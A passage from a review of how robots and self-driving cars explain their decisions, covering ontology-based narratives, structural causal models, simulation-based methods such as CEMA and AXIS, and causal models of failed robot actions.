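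OCRA, an ontology for robots that work with people, defines two kinds of event. In a collaboration, at least two agents share a goal and a plan and carry out the plan while interacting. In a plan adaptation, an agent changes its plan during execution because of how it assesses the current or expected situation. These definitions determine what an explanation has to include, so an explanation of an adaptation needs the old plan, the new plan and the situation that prompted the change. OCRA and KnowRob's episodes both build on the same general-purpose ontology, so the researchers could combine the two without contradictions.

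### Turning stored facts into a narrative

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used this combination in AXON, an algorithm that generates text. AXON takes a type of event, a time interval and a level of detail. At level 1 it retrieves only the event's class. At level 2 it adds everything directly related to the event, such as its participants, and at level 3 it adds facts about those things. It then makes the relations uniform (turning "is participant in" into "has participant"), groups facts by subject, and joins them with words such as "and".

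In one test, a person and a robot were filling a tray together when the person took off a tracking device and left. According to the narrative, the event was not a collaboration and the person was not a participant. Both statements are correct, but readers have to work out that one explains the other.

In a pilot study, 30 people, nearly all with a technical background, watched a video of 12 such events with narratives at one of the three levels. The average usefulness rating was above 6.5 out of 10 at every level and highest at level 2. But the share who said the narratives had greatly helped prepare them to work with the robot rose with the level of detail, from five in ten to seven and then eight. With ten people per group, these differences are weak evidence. The researchers entered the facts by hand after filming, so the study did not test whether a robot could record its own reasons.

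### Comparing two plans

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) extends OCRA to explain why one plan is better than another. For example, a robot asked for a drink can bring tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge. A planner produces a plan for each drink, and the robot stores three qualities of each plan.

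| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing tea | 6 | 27 | 27 s |
| Bringing cola | 8 | 59 | 59 s |

Rules compare the plans on each quality, and lower values count as better. One plan is better overall only if it is better on every quality. The tea plan is better overall here, but if it had needed nine tasks, the rules would have ranked neither plan above the other. Users can write other rules, such as ones that give cost more weight.

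A new algorithm, ACXON, then retrieves facts about both plans, removes those that are the same for both, and states the rest as contrasts. The result begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'" and goes on to the costs and tasks. If the robot selects its plan by these rules, the narrative gives the actual basis of its choice. But it does not mention that the cola plan costs more because the fridge is further away, which is probably what the person wanted to know. It also lists "T5-give object" for tea and "T7-give object" for cola as a difference, although both plans end with the robot handing over a drink. The algorithm compares individual tasks, and these have different names.

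The researchers compared ACXON with running AXON once for each plan, on 30 pairs of plans from three standard planning problems. At the highest level of detail, ACXON reduced the average number of facts from 306 to 91, and the estimated listening time from 13 minutes to just over four. That is still too long to explain a simple decision such as bringing tea. Restricting the comparison to the plans' qualities shortens the text further, but no users judged any of the versions.

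### Adding a language model

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, gave the rewriting to a language model. One person and a robot arm inspected trays of 12 metal drive cases together, 18 times. When the robot was unsure whether a case was damaged, it left the case for the person to check. The method has four steps:

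1. Calculate each run's duration, number of tasks and cost, where cost is the number of times the robot was unsure.
2. Store these in the ontology, compare the runs and classify each as typical or atypical.
3. Use ACXON to write a narrative comparing two runs.
4. Have a language model (gpt-oss, with 20 billion parameters) make the narrative shorter and easier while keeping its meaning.

In the second step, the program finds the shortest range of values for each quality that contains at least 68% of the runs (13 of the 18). A run is typical only if all three of its qualities fall within their ranges, so an unusually fast run counts as atypical too.

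The 18 runs give 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. The table shows averages over these pairs. A higher reading-ease score means easier text, and similarity runs from 0 to 1.

| Level of detail | Words: ontology only | Words: with language model | Reading ease: ontology only | Reading ease: with language model | Similarity of the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
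| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

At level 3, listening time fell from about 12 minutes to under one minute. When the researchers asked the model for an even shorter version, the level 3 text halved to about 61 words. Generating an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is too slow for conversation. One explanation was 941 words long and almost unreadable.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the model preserved the meaning of the narratives, but their measure cannot establish this because it only compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so they would score a perfect 1 even though they contradict each other. A better check would extract the facts from the new text and look each one up in the ontology.

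The model also partly determines which facts are included. The level 3 narratives were more than twice as long as the level 2 narratives, but the model's rewrites of the two were nearly the same length. Most of the extra detail that ACXON retrieved was therefore condensed or lost, and the ontology had no control over which facts were kept. Someone still has to check the model's output, even if the facts it receives are sound.

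### A robot that traces its beliefs

*Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes an architecture that ties explanation more closely to planning. A two-armed Baxter robot rearranges blocks, fruit and toys on a table. It plans with a logic program that contains classes of objects, relations between them, and rules about actions, such as "an object below another object cannot be picked up". Learned models process the images, and the program adds a relation as a fact only when its probability is high enough.

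The logic allows defaults, which hold unless there is evidence against them. The robot can assume that books are in the study and withdraw that assumption when it sees one elsewhere. In the ontologies described above, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one.

To explain a belief, the program finds the rules that conclude it and keeps those whose conditions the robot currently accepts. It repeats this for each condition until no further rules apply, then answers from one of the shortest chains. For example, the robot may believe that a stack is unstable because the upper object has a small base, and that the base is small because a big object is resting on a small one. The program also uses these rules to answer questions about actions.

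| Question | How the program finds the answer | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you pick up the blue block? | It looks for a later action that was impossible before this one and possible after it. | I had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one. |
| Why did you not put the blue block on the tennis ball? | It looks for a rule that forbids the action and whose conditions were true. | The ball has an irregular surface. |
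| What would happen if the ball were rolled? | It simulates the action using its rules. | The structure of blocks would be unstable. |

The first answer comes close to a counterfactual, because it identifies an obstacle that would have remained if the robot had not acted. It does not explain why the robot chose this plan over others that were equally good. The trace also does not extend into perception. Asked why it had believed the red cube was below the blue one, the robot answered that it had observed this. If the image model had been wrong, the trace would not have shown why.

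To test the effect of incomplete knowledge, Sridharan removed five rules from the robot's knowledge and let the robot relearn them from its mistakes. The test used 40 real arrangements of objects, with 200 plans and 800 questions. The share of incorrect plans fell from 49% without the five rules to zero with the learned rules. Answers to "why this action?" questions included 66.8% of the relevant facts without the rules and 95.3% with the learned ones. For "why not?" questions, the share rose from 64% to 100%.

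These scores are based on how well each answer matched the one the designer expected, so they measure correctness rather than faithfulness. If the robot lacked a rule when it made the plan, an answer that left out that rule may still have been faithful. No users took part in the evaluation.

### Why a derivation is not a cause

Rausa, Augello and Lieto, in *Towards an Ontology of Human Explanations of Robotic Behavior*, distinguish between explanations that deduce an event from a general law and causal explanations, which describe how one part of a system affects another. The rule "Vulnerable road users on crossings have priority" lets us deduce what the car should do, but the deduction is equally valid if the car drives straight on. Wording is a poor guide to which kind of explanation someone is giving. Rausa and colleagues use lists of keywords to sort what people say about robots, and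 "consequence" is on the lists for both kinds.

"The car braked because the cyclist was a vulnerable road user" is a causal claim if it implies that the car would not have braked for something in another class. As in the Molly problem, an engineer can test this by rerunning the planner with her class changed. A derivation may include a rule that made no difference, even if the planner used that derivation. If the cyclist had priority both because of her class and because a light was green for her, removing either rule alone would leave the car's duty unchanged. Such cases require a method designed for causal analysis, such as a structural causal model.

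The robot's design determines whether the planner used the rule. Sridharan's robot plans with the rules it cites. An end-to-end policy has no such rules, so an ontology added beside it can justify the braking without explaining what caused it. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe attempts to link the two by training small networks to recognise an ontology's concepts in the internal activity of a larger network. As with captions added to a driving model, success would not show that the larger network's decision depended on those concepts.

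Ontologies also take a lot of work. According to Confalonieri and Guizzardi, building one for every dataset can take too long, and adapting a general one requires people to supervise and adjust the links between data and concepts. Gaps in a finished ontology are hard to notice. If it has no class for people on e-scooters, the reasoner derives no priority for them and gives no warning that the class is missing. OCRA had one such gap. It could express that one plan was better or worse than another, but not that two were equally good, until the researchers who compared the drink plans added that relation.

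### What defenders of ontologies reply

One defence of ontologies is that explanation is impossible without defined meanings. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) cites Guizzardi and Guarino's argument that "explanation presupposes semantics, and semantics presupposes ontology". This is persuasive for checking explanations, since nobody can verify "the car had to yield" without agreeing on what "yield" means. But it does not follow that every robot needs a formal ontology on board, since people explained braking to each other long before anyone wrote one.

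In *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis answer the complaint about incomplete knowledge by arguing that logic programs with defaults are designed for it and that modern solvers can handle large collections of rules. Learning can fill some of the gaps. In 20 attempts, Sridharan's robot recovered 78% of the missing rules exactly, or 95% counting those with superfluous conditions. The robot learns from failed plans and unexpected outcomes, and the architecture can also learn from active exploration and from people's descriptions of the behaviour they want. Learning from failure is acceptable when the result is a fallen block, but not when a car could hit an e-scooter rider, so someone would have to describe such riders to the car beforehand.

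An ontology can also represent causes. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a theory in which situations activate an object's dispositions, which produce events that bring about new situations. They acknowledge that few ontologies model causality. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest adding causal models to their method for comparing plans. An ontology would then store the results of such a model or of an experiment. For example, if the car did not brake in a rerun without the cyclist, a program could record a causal relation between cyclist-1 and the braking. It could then use the class hierarchy to describe her to a passenger as "a cyclist".

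## How the causes of a decision are found

To find out whether a cyclist made a self-driving car brake, someone has to work out what the car would have done if she hadn't been there. They can write down how each quantity in the decision depends on the others, change one, and recalculate. Or they can make the change and rerun the car's own software. Either way, they have to decide what to change and what to hold fixed.

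### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how some of them determine others. In Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008), factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables, and each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value. The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. For example, a wet road lengthens a car's stopping distance, but a longer stopping distance caused by worn tyres does not make the road wet.

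An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing the value. If people cycle less in the rain, seeing a dry road is a reason to expect more cyclists. Setting the road to dry in the model doesn't change the number of cyclists, so any change in the car's behaviour is caused by the road surface.

Suppose the braking car's planner follows a simple rule. It brakes now if it predicts a conflict and its stopping distance is at least the distance left. It predicts a conflict when the car and the cyclist would reach the crossing point within a second of each other, and here the gap is about 0.7 seconds. The car travels at 12 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react, and then slows at 3 m/s² on a wet road or 6 m/s² on a dry one:

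stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

- Wet road: 12 × 0.5 + 12² / (2 × 3) = 6 + 24 = 30 m
- Dry road: 12 × 0.5 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 6 + 12 = 18 m

The crossing point is 28 m ahead. The table shows the result of changing one fact at a time.

| Intervention | Conflict predicted? | Stopping distance | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 30 m | Brakes now |
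| Remove the cyclist | No | 30 m | Does not brake |
| Make the road dry | Yes | 18 m | Brakes later, with 18 m left |
| Remove the van | Yes | 30 m | Brakes now |

The cyclist and the wet surface are both causes of the car's braking now, because changing either one would have prevented it. The van is not a cause, since none of the equations depends on it.

The conclusion about the van holds only for this model. On a wet road, the rule is to brake 30 m before the crossing point, but the car braked at 28 m, too late to stop in time. If the planner applies its rule five times a second, the car moves 2.4 m between checks, so the previous check may have come at 30.4 m, just before braking was due. But the van may also have hidden the cyclist until the car was 28 m away. A model of that situation needs another equation, in which the van affects when the car detects her. In that model, the van is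 a cause of the delay in braking. Halpern and Pearl accept that a fact can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. They argue that people should then debate which model better represents the situation, as lawyers already do.

The variables also have to represent the information the planner received, even if it was wrong. When a car has recorded a plastic bag as a cyclist, for example, the variable has to represent a cyclist.

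### Choosing among the causes

An explanation can rarely include every cause, and the question often determines which one to give. "Why did the car brake at all?" compares braking with not braking. Removing the cyclist is the only change in the table that prevents braking, so she is the cause to give. On a dry road, the car would still have braked for her, but 10 m further on.

A passenger who asks "Why did it brake now rather than later?" is comparing two cases that both include the cyclist. The vehicle brakes later only if the road is made dry, so the wet surface is the answer. "Because of a cyclist" would be true but wouldn't explain the timing.

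The calculation also finds causes that people would not normally mention. At 30 km/h instead of 43, the car would have needed only about 16 m to stop on the wet road and would have braked later. Its speed was therefore a cause of its braking when it did, in the same sense as the wet surface. Whether an explanation should mention the speed probably depends on the speed limit. An investigator would want to hear about it first if the limit was 30 km/h, but 43 km/h would be unremarkable under a limit of 50.

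Structural equations do not mark one speed as normal and another as excessive. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that these equations alone do not match most people's judgements about causes, and added a theory of defaults, meaning what people expect to be the case. For a car, traffic law could supply some of these defaults. An ontology of road rules would then help to select causes even where the planner had not used the rules in its calculation.

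### When either of two causes is enough

The table uses the "but for" test from law, under which one fact caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose there is also a red traffic light, with its stop line 28 m ahead. Suppose too that the planner brakes for either a predicted conflict or a red light once the car's stopping distance is at least the distance left. If either the cyclist or the red light were absent, the car would still have braked now for the other. Neither is therefore a cause under the test, and the only cause left is the wet road. That can't be the whole explanation, because the car would not have braked for a wet road alone.

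Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause (a cause of one particular event) deals with such cases, but its three versions give different answers here. The 2001 and 2005 versions let us suppose, within limits, that other facts had been different. If the light had been green, removing the cyclist would have prevented the braking, so she counts as a cause. The red light counts as a cause by the same argument.

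Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule, and the rest of this example follows that modified version. A set of facts is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
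3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The light was red, so we can no longer suppose it was green when we test whether the cyclist was a cause. Removing only the cyclist never prevents the braking, and neither does changing only the light. Doing both prevents it, so the cyclist and the red light are each part of a single cause. The wet road is still a cause by itself. We could accurately tell a passenger that the car stopped for a red light and a cyclist, either of which would have been enough.

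The answer changes if the planner checks the light first and, when it is red, brakes without looking for conflicts. The cyclist then had no influence, although she would have made the car brake if the light had been green. Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. To show that Suzy's throw is the cause, we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and find that without her throw the bottle survives. In the car, we hold fixed that the conflict check never triggered braking. With a green light the car then doesn't brake, so the red light is the cause and the cyclist is not part of it.

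Both planners brake in exactly the same situations, so an investigator can't distinguish them by rerunning them with different scenes. The investigator has to read the code or a log of which check triggered the braking. This is a good reason to record intermediate results, even when the inputs and the final command are available.

Halpern tests the modified definition on examples, and writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. When explaining a robot's decision, it matters more to make clear that both the cyclist and the light were involved than to choose a particular version of the definition. A program that relied on the simple test would fail to make this clear.

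### Simulating what else could have happened

A planner that compares many paths is hard to reduce to a few equations. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a structural causal model of traffic that includes every relevant factor is hard for users to interpret, may become too large to compute with, and may need frequent rebuilding as the situation changes. Their method, CEMA, simulates the traffic many times instead.

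CEMA needs a record of how all the vehicles moved, a question about one action, and a program that can simulate how the scene might continue. The researchers used IGP2, a planner that predicts other drivers' goals and searches for a good path by simulating the outcomes. They coded the questions by hand. CEMA then works as follows:

1. It rewinds the scene to a moment before the action. To find out how other vehicles influenced the car, it goes back further and also erases the car's previous action.
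2. It simulates 100 continuations, drawing the other vehicles' goals and paths at random from IGP2's predictions, while IGP2 generates the car's own path.
3. For each continuation, it records whether the car took the action, how long it needed to reach its destination, how hard it accelerated and whether it crashed.
4. To find a purpose, it compares the average results of the continuations with and without the action. The largest difference comes first.
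5. To find causes among the other vehicles, it fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from weighted factors. The factors include whether a vehicle slowed down, stopped or turned, and those with the largest weights come first.
6. A program with fixed grammar rules turns the top results into a sentence.

The random draws in step 2 have to include behaviour that IGP2 rated very unlikely, or CEMA could not detect its effect on the decision. CEMA therefore adds 0.1 to the probability of each option and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a driver has two possible goals and IGP2 gave one a probability of zero, that goal still comes up in 0.1 / 1.2 ≈ 8% of the continuations.

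In one test, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. CEMA's first explanation is that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. When asked why that is faster, it gives the other vehicle's lower speed as the cause, and when asked about the lower speed, it adds that the vehicle will decelerate and turn right. CEMA can therefore give the purpose of a decision, which people tend to like in an explanation, and the event that made that purpose relevant.

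CEMA's causes agreed with expert explanations in all four scenarios. It still found the main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave 180 factors. It also found the right causes with few simulations. In a survey of 200 people, participants rated its written explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by members of the public. The agreement with experts is better evidence than these ratings, which measure plausibility. But the test covered only four scenarios, and the expert explanations came from the paper that introduced IGP2, which shares an author with the CEMA paper.

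In the cyclist example, this version of CEMA could identify the cyclist as a cause of the braking, but not the wet road. Its factors describe only how vehicles move, and its simulations vary only what road users do. The road would be wet in all 100 continuations, so wetness could not help predict when the car brakes. Developers could add the road surface as a factor and vary it, but only if they thought of it first. They therefore still have to choose the variables, even without a fixed causal graph.

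The regression weights are also correlations across simulations rather than the results of separate interventions. A vehicle that is about to turn right nearly always slows down, so the regression may not separate the effects of turning and slowing on the car's decision. Some of what other vehicles do after the car acts could also be a response to its action. Rerunning the planner with the other vehicle slowing down but not turning would separate the two factors.

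### Letting a language model choose the experiments

A successor to CEMA makes such changes one at a time. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, call it AXIS. It gives a language model the record of a driving scene and a question, such as why a vehicle changed lanes. The model can then send four kinds of request to a simulator:

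- add a vehicle with a given start and destination
- remove a vehicle
- make a vehicle do something else from a given moment
- report what a vehicle was doing at a given moment

The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the movements and the car's results as text. The model drafts an explanation, then either runs another experiment or writes a final answer, with a limit of ten rounds. According to the output of the model DeepSeek-R1, the car in the lane-change scene stayed in its lane when the other vehicle didn't merge and when it was absent. Both changes are interventions, like removing the cyclist.

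The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, some with hidden vehicles or irrational drivers. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations by comparing them with the researchers' own. For all five models, correctness scores were 0.23 to 0.64 points higher on a five-point scale with the simulator than without it. Claude 3.5 also tried to predict the vehicles' goals and next actions using each explanation. Its accuracy on goals rose for four of the models, while its accuracy on next actions rose for two and fell for three.

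These results probably overstate the benefit. The AXIS results use the explanation from whichever round had the best combined score for preference and correctness, while the comparison without a simulator had only one attempt. If scores vary by chance, the best of several attempts will tend to beat a single one. The prediction accuracies also had standard errors of about 0.1, as large as many of the differences, and no people judged the explanations.

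Even with a simulator, the model can choose unhelpful experiments or report them incorrectly. In later rounds, Llama 3.3 sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then based its whole explanation on that result. The remove request also takes only one vehicle at a time. If two vehicles would each have been enough to make the car brake, removing either one changes nothing, and the model could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. A simple safeguard would be to remove pairs of vehicles whenever no single removal makes a difference.

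### Why an action failed

When a household robot drops something, people often want to know why the action failed rather than why the robot chose it. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) answer such questions with a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes.

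In one study's main example, a robot stacks one cube on another. Six variables describe each attempt: how far off-centre the upper cube was in each of two directions, how high above the lower cube the robot released it, the colour of each cube, and whether the stack held. The robot made 20,000 attempts in simulation, with random offsets, heights and colours. Because these values were random, a hidden common cause could not explain any link between them and success. A program then learned from the attempts which variables affect the outcome and how strongly. It correctly found that the offsets and height mattered and the colours did not.

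To explain a failure, the method searches for the smallest change that raises the predicted chance of success above 80%. In one case, the upper cube was 1.5 cm off-centre and the robot released it at a height of 5 cm, which gave a 58% predicted chance of success. Lowering the height by one step, to between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, would have raised that chance to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high.

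Moving the cube one step closer to the centre would also have prevented the failure. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that the search order determines which of the two explanations the robot gives. The explanation therefore describes only one of the ways to avoid the failure according to the model, and a robot that can aim better but can't lower its arm would need the other explanation.

The researchers compared the model with 180 real attempts on each of two robots. The match between predicted and observed success rates scored 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. They did not measure how many of the explanations were right. The largest errors were at greater heights. Real stacks started to fail at around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than in the simulation, so the advice to release the cube between 3.2 and 4.5 cm might not have worked on a real robot.

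Their second task, dropping a ball into a bowl, plate or glass, shows a limit of learning causes from data. The program found that the container's type, height, size and curvature were linked, but it could not determine the direction of cause and effect for four of the links. The researchers set those directions by hand.

A causal model should help a robot avoid failures as well as explain them. The robot in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) used a causal model to predict failures and correct its action beforehand. This prevented around 75% of stacking errors, even in stacks of three cubes, where a poorly placed first cube could make the third fall. Successful prevention is stronger evidence for the causes in the model than a convincing explanation of a past failure, because the correction only works if changing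 the supposed cause changes the outcome.

### Learned agents and their goals

The network for stacking cubes describes the world but not how the robot decides. The same is largely true of action influence models, which Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) to explain agents that learn by trial and error. An action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow is tied to an action, so a variable can have a different equation for each action that affects it.

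The main example is an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables, such as the number of supply depots and of enemy units destroyed. The researchers draw the arrows by hand. While the agent trains, regression fits the equations to records of what happened after each action. To answer "why did you do this?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and keeps only the beginning and end of the chain. For "why not?", it does the same for the alternative and reports the differences.

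When asked why it did not build barracks, the agent explained that building a supply depot was better because the goal was to have more depots and ultimately destroy more enemy units and buildings. It had one depot at the time. In the model, barracks would be the right choice with three depots.

The researchers tested these explanations with 120 people. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who got them predicted the agent's behaviour significantly better and were more satisfied than those who got other explanations, but did not trust the agent significantly more.

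The purpose given in the explanation is accurate only if the agent's choice depended on it. The equations describe what supply depots do in the game, and they would be the same if the agent had merely learned to build a depot at a certain time. But the explanation can be tested. If the number of depots was the reason, the agent should build barracks in an otherwise identical situation with three depots. Madumal and colleagues checked how well the models predict agents' actions in six game and control tasks, and the 2020 survey calls the accuracy reasonable. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a decision tree that represents the agent's policy, which brings the explanation closer to how the agent chooses if the tree imitates the policy well.

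*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the method for needing a causal graph made by hand. Madumal and colleagues had argued that choosing the directions of the graph's arrows is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that data can show whether those directions are wrong. Their argument is reasonable for a game with nine variables, but much less so for a street. The survey also describes later systems that learn a small causal graph from the agent's own experience, including one by Herlau and Larsen.

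### Links between the steps of a plan

A robot that plans in discrete steps already has a kind of causal model. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are true afterwards. A causal link connects two actions if the first produces a fact that the second needs and nothing in between undoes it. Turning on a coffee machine, for example, makes it possible to press the button for coffee. Several explanation programs treat such links as purposes and report that the robot took the first action to make the second possible.

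Lindner and Olz's *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* gives an example of how this goes wrong. A robot has to serve a cola and always keep one in the fridge, which holds only one. It serves the cola and then refills the fridge. Serving the cola empties the fridge, and refilling requires an empty fridge, so there is a causal link between the two actions. The resulting explanation is that the robot serves the cola in order to refill the fridge later, even though serving it was one of the robot's tasks.

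The opposite error, missing a real cause, is also possible. A robot might pass too close to someone and then apologise because its goals require an apology after such a violation. But apologising has no preconditions, since the robot can say sorry at any time. There is therefore no causal link between the two actions, and an explanation based on such links can't connect the apology to its obvious cause.

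Lindner and Olz therefore distinguish facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. A fact makes an action necessary if, had the fact been false at that moment, the robot could have skipped the action and still reached its goals with some or none of the later actions in the plan. Refilling would have been unnecessary if there had still been a cola in the fridge, and the apology would have been unnecessary if there had been no violation. This definition now gives the correct result in both cases, and the robot can say that serving the cola made refilling necessary.

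The new test is a "but for" test, though, and has the weakness of such tests. Suppose the robot passed too close to someone and also interrupted her, and one apology covers both. If only one violation were removed, the other would still make the apology necessary, so under the definition neither violation made it necessary. Changing sets of facts together, as Halpern's definition allows, would solve this.

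Causal links also don't explain why the robot chose this plan over another. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of explanation in robotics, describes a method by Krarup and colleagues for explaining that choice. If someone asks why the robot did A rather than B, the program adds B to the planning problem as a requirement, plans again, and compares the two plans. The person can then ask about the new plan. The comparison shows what B would have led to, so it can explain the choice if the planner selects plans by the quantities compared, such as cost.

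### Where the causal model comes from

All of these methods depend on a description of how one thing affects another. Engineers can write it, a program can learn it from simulations, or someone can rerun the robot's own planner and use that as the description.

Engineers know things that no data set contains, such as the order in which a planner makes its checks, but they tend to describe the system as they designed it. If a fault makes the planner ignore predicted conflicts when it rains, a causal model based on the design documents will still show a cyclist causing the car to brake. Engineers also choose which variables to leave out of the model. After an accident, a manufacturer would have an interest in including few variables for its own software, so an investigator should be able to add some.

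Models learned from simulation can include causes nobody thought to write down, but only among the variables someone chose to vary. They also reproduce errors in the simulator's physics, which underestimated how often high drops fail in the stacking task. Logs from real robots avoid these errors, but they only cover what the robots actually did. If a car always slows down in the rain, its logs can't show how it would behave at high speed on a wet road.

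Rerunning the planner on a changed scene is the most direct way to find what caused a decision, because the result comes from the software that made it. This is especially useful when the software is too complex to model. Apart from the change being tested, the rerun must use the same software version, settings, recorded inputs and any random numbers, or the decision may change for unrelated reasons. The changed scene should also be possible. If an engineer removes a cyclist but leaves another car braking for her, the planner may respond to that car's unexplained braking. Removing an object cleanly is harder for learned policies that take camera images.

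A rerun also can't reveal causes in parts of the robot that it leaves out. For the test-track car that stopped near cyclists, the rerun would have to include both the planner and the emergency braking procedure.

Marfil and colleagues sorted nine approaches by Pearl and Mackenzie's three levels of causal reasoning: observing regularities, predicting the effects of an action, and working out what would have happened if something had been different. They placed six approaches at the second level and three at the third. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method, which is at the second level, can predict that 91% of cubes released from a lower height would stay up. It can't determine whether a particular fallen cube would have stayed up, which might also depend on how it slipped from the gripper. The review omits some recent work, since its count of publications stops in January 2024 and its table includes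 neither CEMA nor AXIS.

The review also describes how a robot might look for a cause it never perceived. For example, a robot carrying a box hits a pothole it has not seen, and the box falls. The robot could try out possible causes in an internal simulator, such as bumps of different sizes, and compare the simulated jolt with the one its motion sensor recorded. This proposal has not been tested as a system. According to Marfil and colleagues, one of the hardest parts is translating quickly enough, while the robot is working, between the numbers a simulator needs and the symbols in which the robot stores its knowledge.

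The most promising way to find the causes of a decision may be to identify possible causes with a simple causal model and test them on the real software. Marfil and colleagues describe a method by Gjærum and colleagues that already works this way. A decision tree with simple formulas approximates a robot's controller and is used to find a state in which the controller might have acted differently. The program then runs the controller on that state, and the explanation reports the resulting action. If the tree approximates the controller poorly, it may produce unhelpful states or miss a cause, but the action reported for each state will still be the controller's own.

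## How the same causes are put into words for each audience

In the planner's calculation, the car braked because of a cyclist and a wet road. Before a passenger or an investigator can use that result, a person or a program has to make five choices:

1. Select the causes. A short explanation can omit the parked van, which made no difference in the simple model.
2. Choose the level of detail. "A cyclist" is enough for a passenger, while a developer needs her distance and speed.
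3. Choose the contrast, such as braking now rather than later.
4. Word the message, using either fixed phrases or a language model.
5. Choose when and how to deliver it. The car can speak before it brakes, show a text afterwards or write an entry in a log.

These choices depend on one another. The contrast often determines which cause to give, so a program that selects causes first may have to select again once it has the question.

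How much a robot explains, and when, can also depend on how its software is built. LeMasurier (2024) describes a proposal by Han and colleagues for robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are hierarchical programs of tasks and the conditions for carrying them out. They sorted the parts of each tree into goals, subgoals, steps and actions, so that the robot could explain itself briefly and answer follow-up questions in more detail, which users preferred. But a behaviour tree alone only lets a robot explain a failure after it has happened, and the robot also has to predict failures if it is to warn someone beforehand.

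### A tree of rules, observations and actions

In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues proposed generating a self-driving car's explanations from a tree. As Omeiza describes it, the tree combines the car's actions, observations from the scene graph, and the road rules that constrain the car's planning. The basic sentence gives the action, then "because", then the relevant observations and rules. Different routes through the tree answer different questions, as in this simplified example of a car at a red light.

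| Question | Route through the tree | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you stop? | Follow the branch that led to the action | The car stopped because the light was red and cars must wait at a red light. |
| Why did you not drive on? | Find the branch for the other action and see what differs | The car did not drive on because the light was not green. |
| What if the light were green? | Change the observation and follow the new branch | The car would drive on. |

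The basic sentence has a place for a road rule even when no rule affected the decision. The braking car's planner compared arrival times and distances without applying a road rule, so adding "and cars must give way to cyclists" would mix a justification into a causal explanation.

The evaluation was the 101-person quiz described earlier, in which readers of "why-not" captions scored highest. Participants also rated how much they agreed with the road rules used in the scenes. The "why-not" group agreed most (3.57 out of 5) and the "what" group least (3.18). Participants who agreed more with the rules tended to score slightly higher on the quiz.

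The researchers wrote the captions by hand from templates, so these results concern the wording and don't show whether a program would have found the right route through the tree. Omeiza and Kunze report that the researchers also worked out by hand who was accountable on each path in a left-turn scene. Omeiza limits the method to passengers, because an investigator would also need to know how the perception system arrived at its observations.

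### Learning from a driving instructor

To find out how an expert explains driving, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded a British driving instructor thinking aloud as he drove through London and analysed three one-hour videos. The instructor usually announced what he saw, then what he planned to do, and made general remarks once the car was moving steadily. For each observation, he gave the type of road user, what it was doing and where it was. When there was a lot to see, he picked out what mattered most.

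The researchers then built a program that follows the same order, from observation to action:

1. People label each video frame with the most influential road user in each lane, the traffic light, the car's current action and its next action.
2. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, learns to predict the current action from the other labels.
3. The program selects one representative tree from those that voted for the winning action, and lists the conditions along its path.
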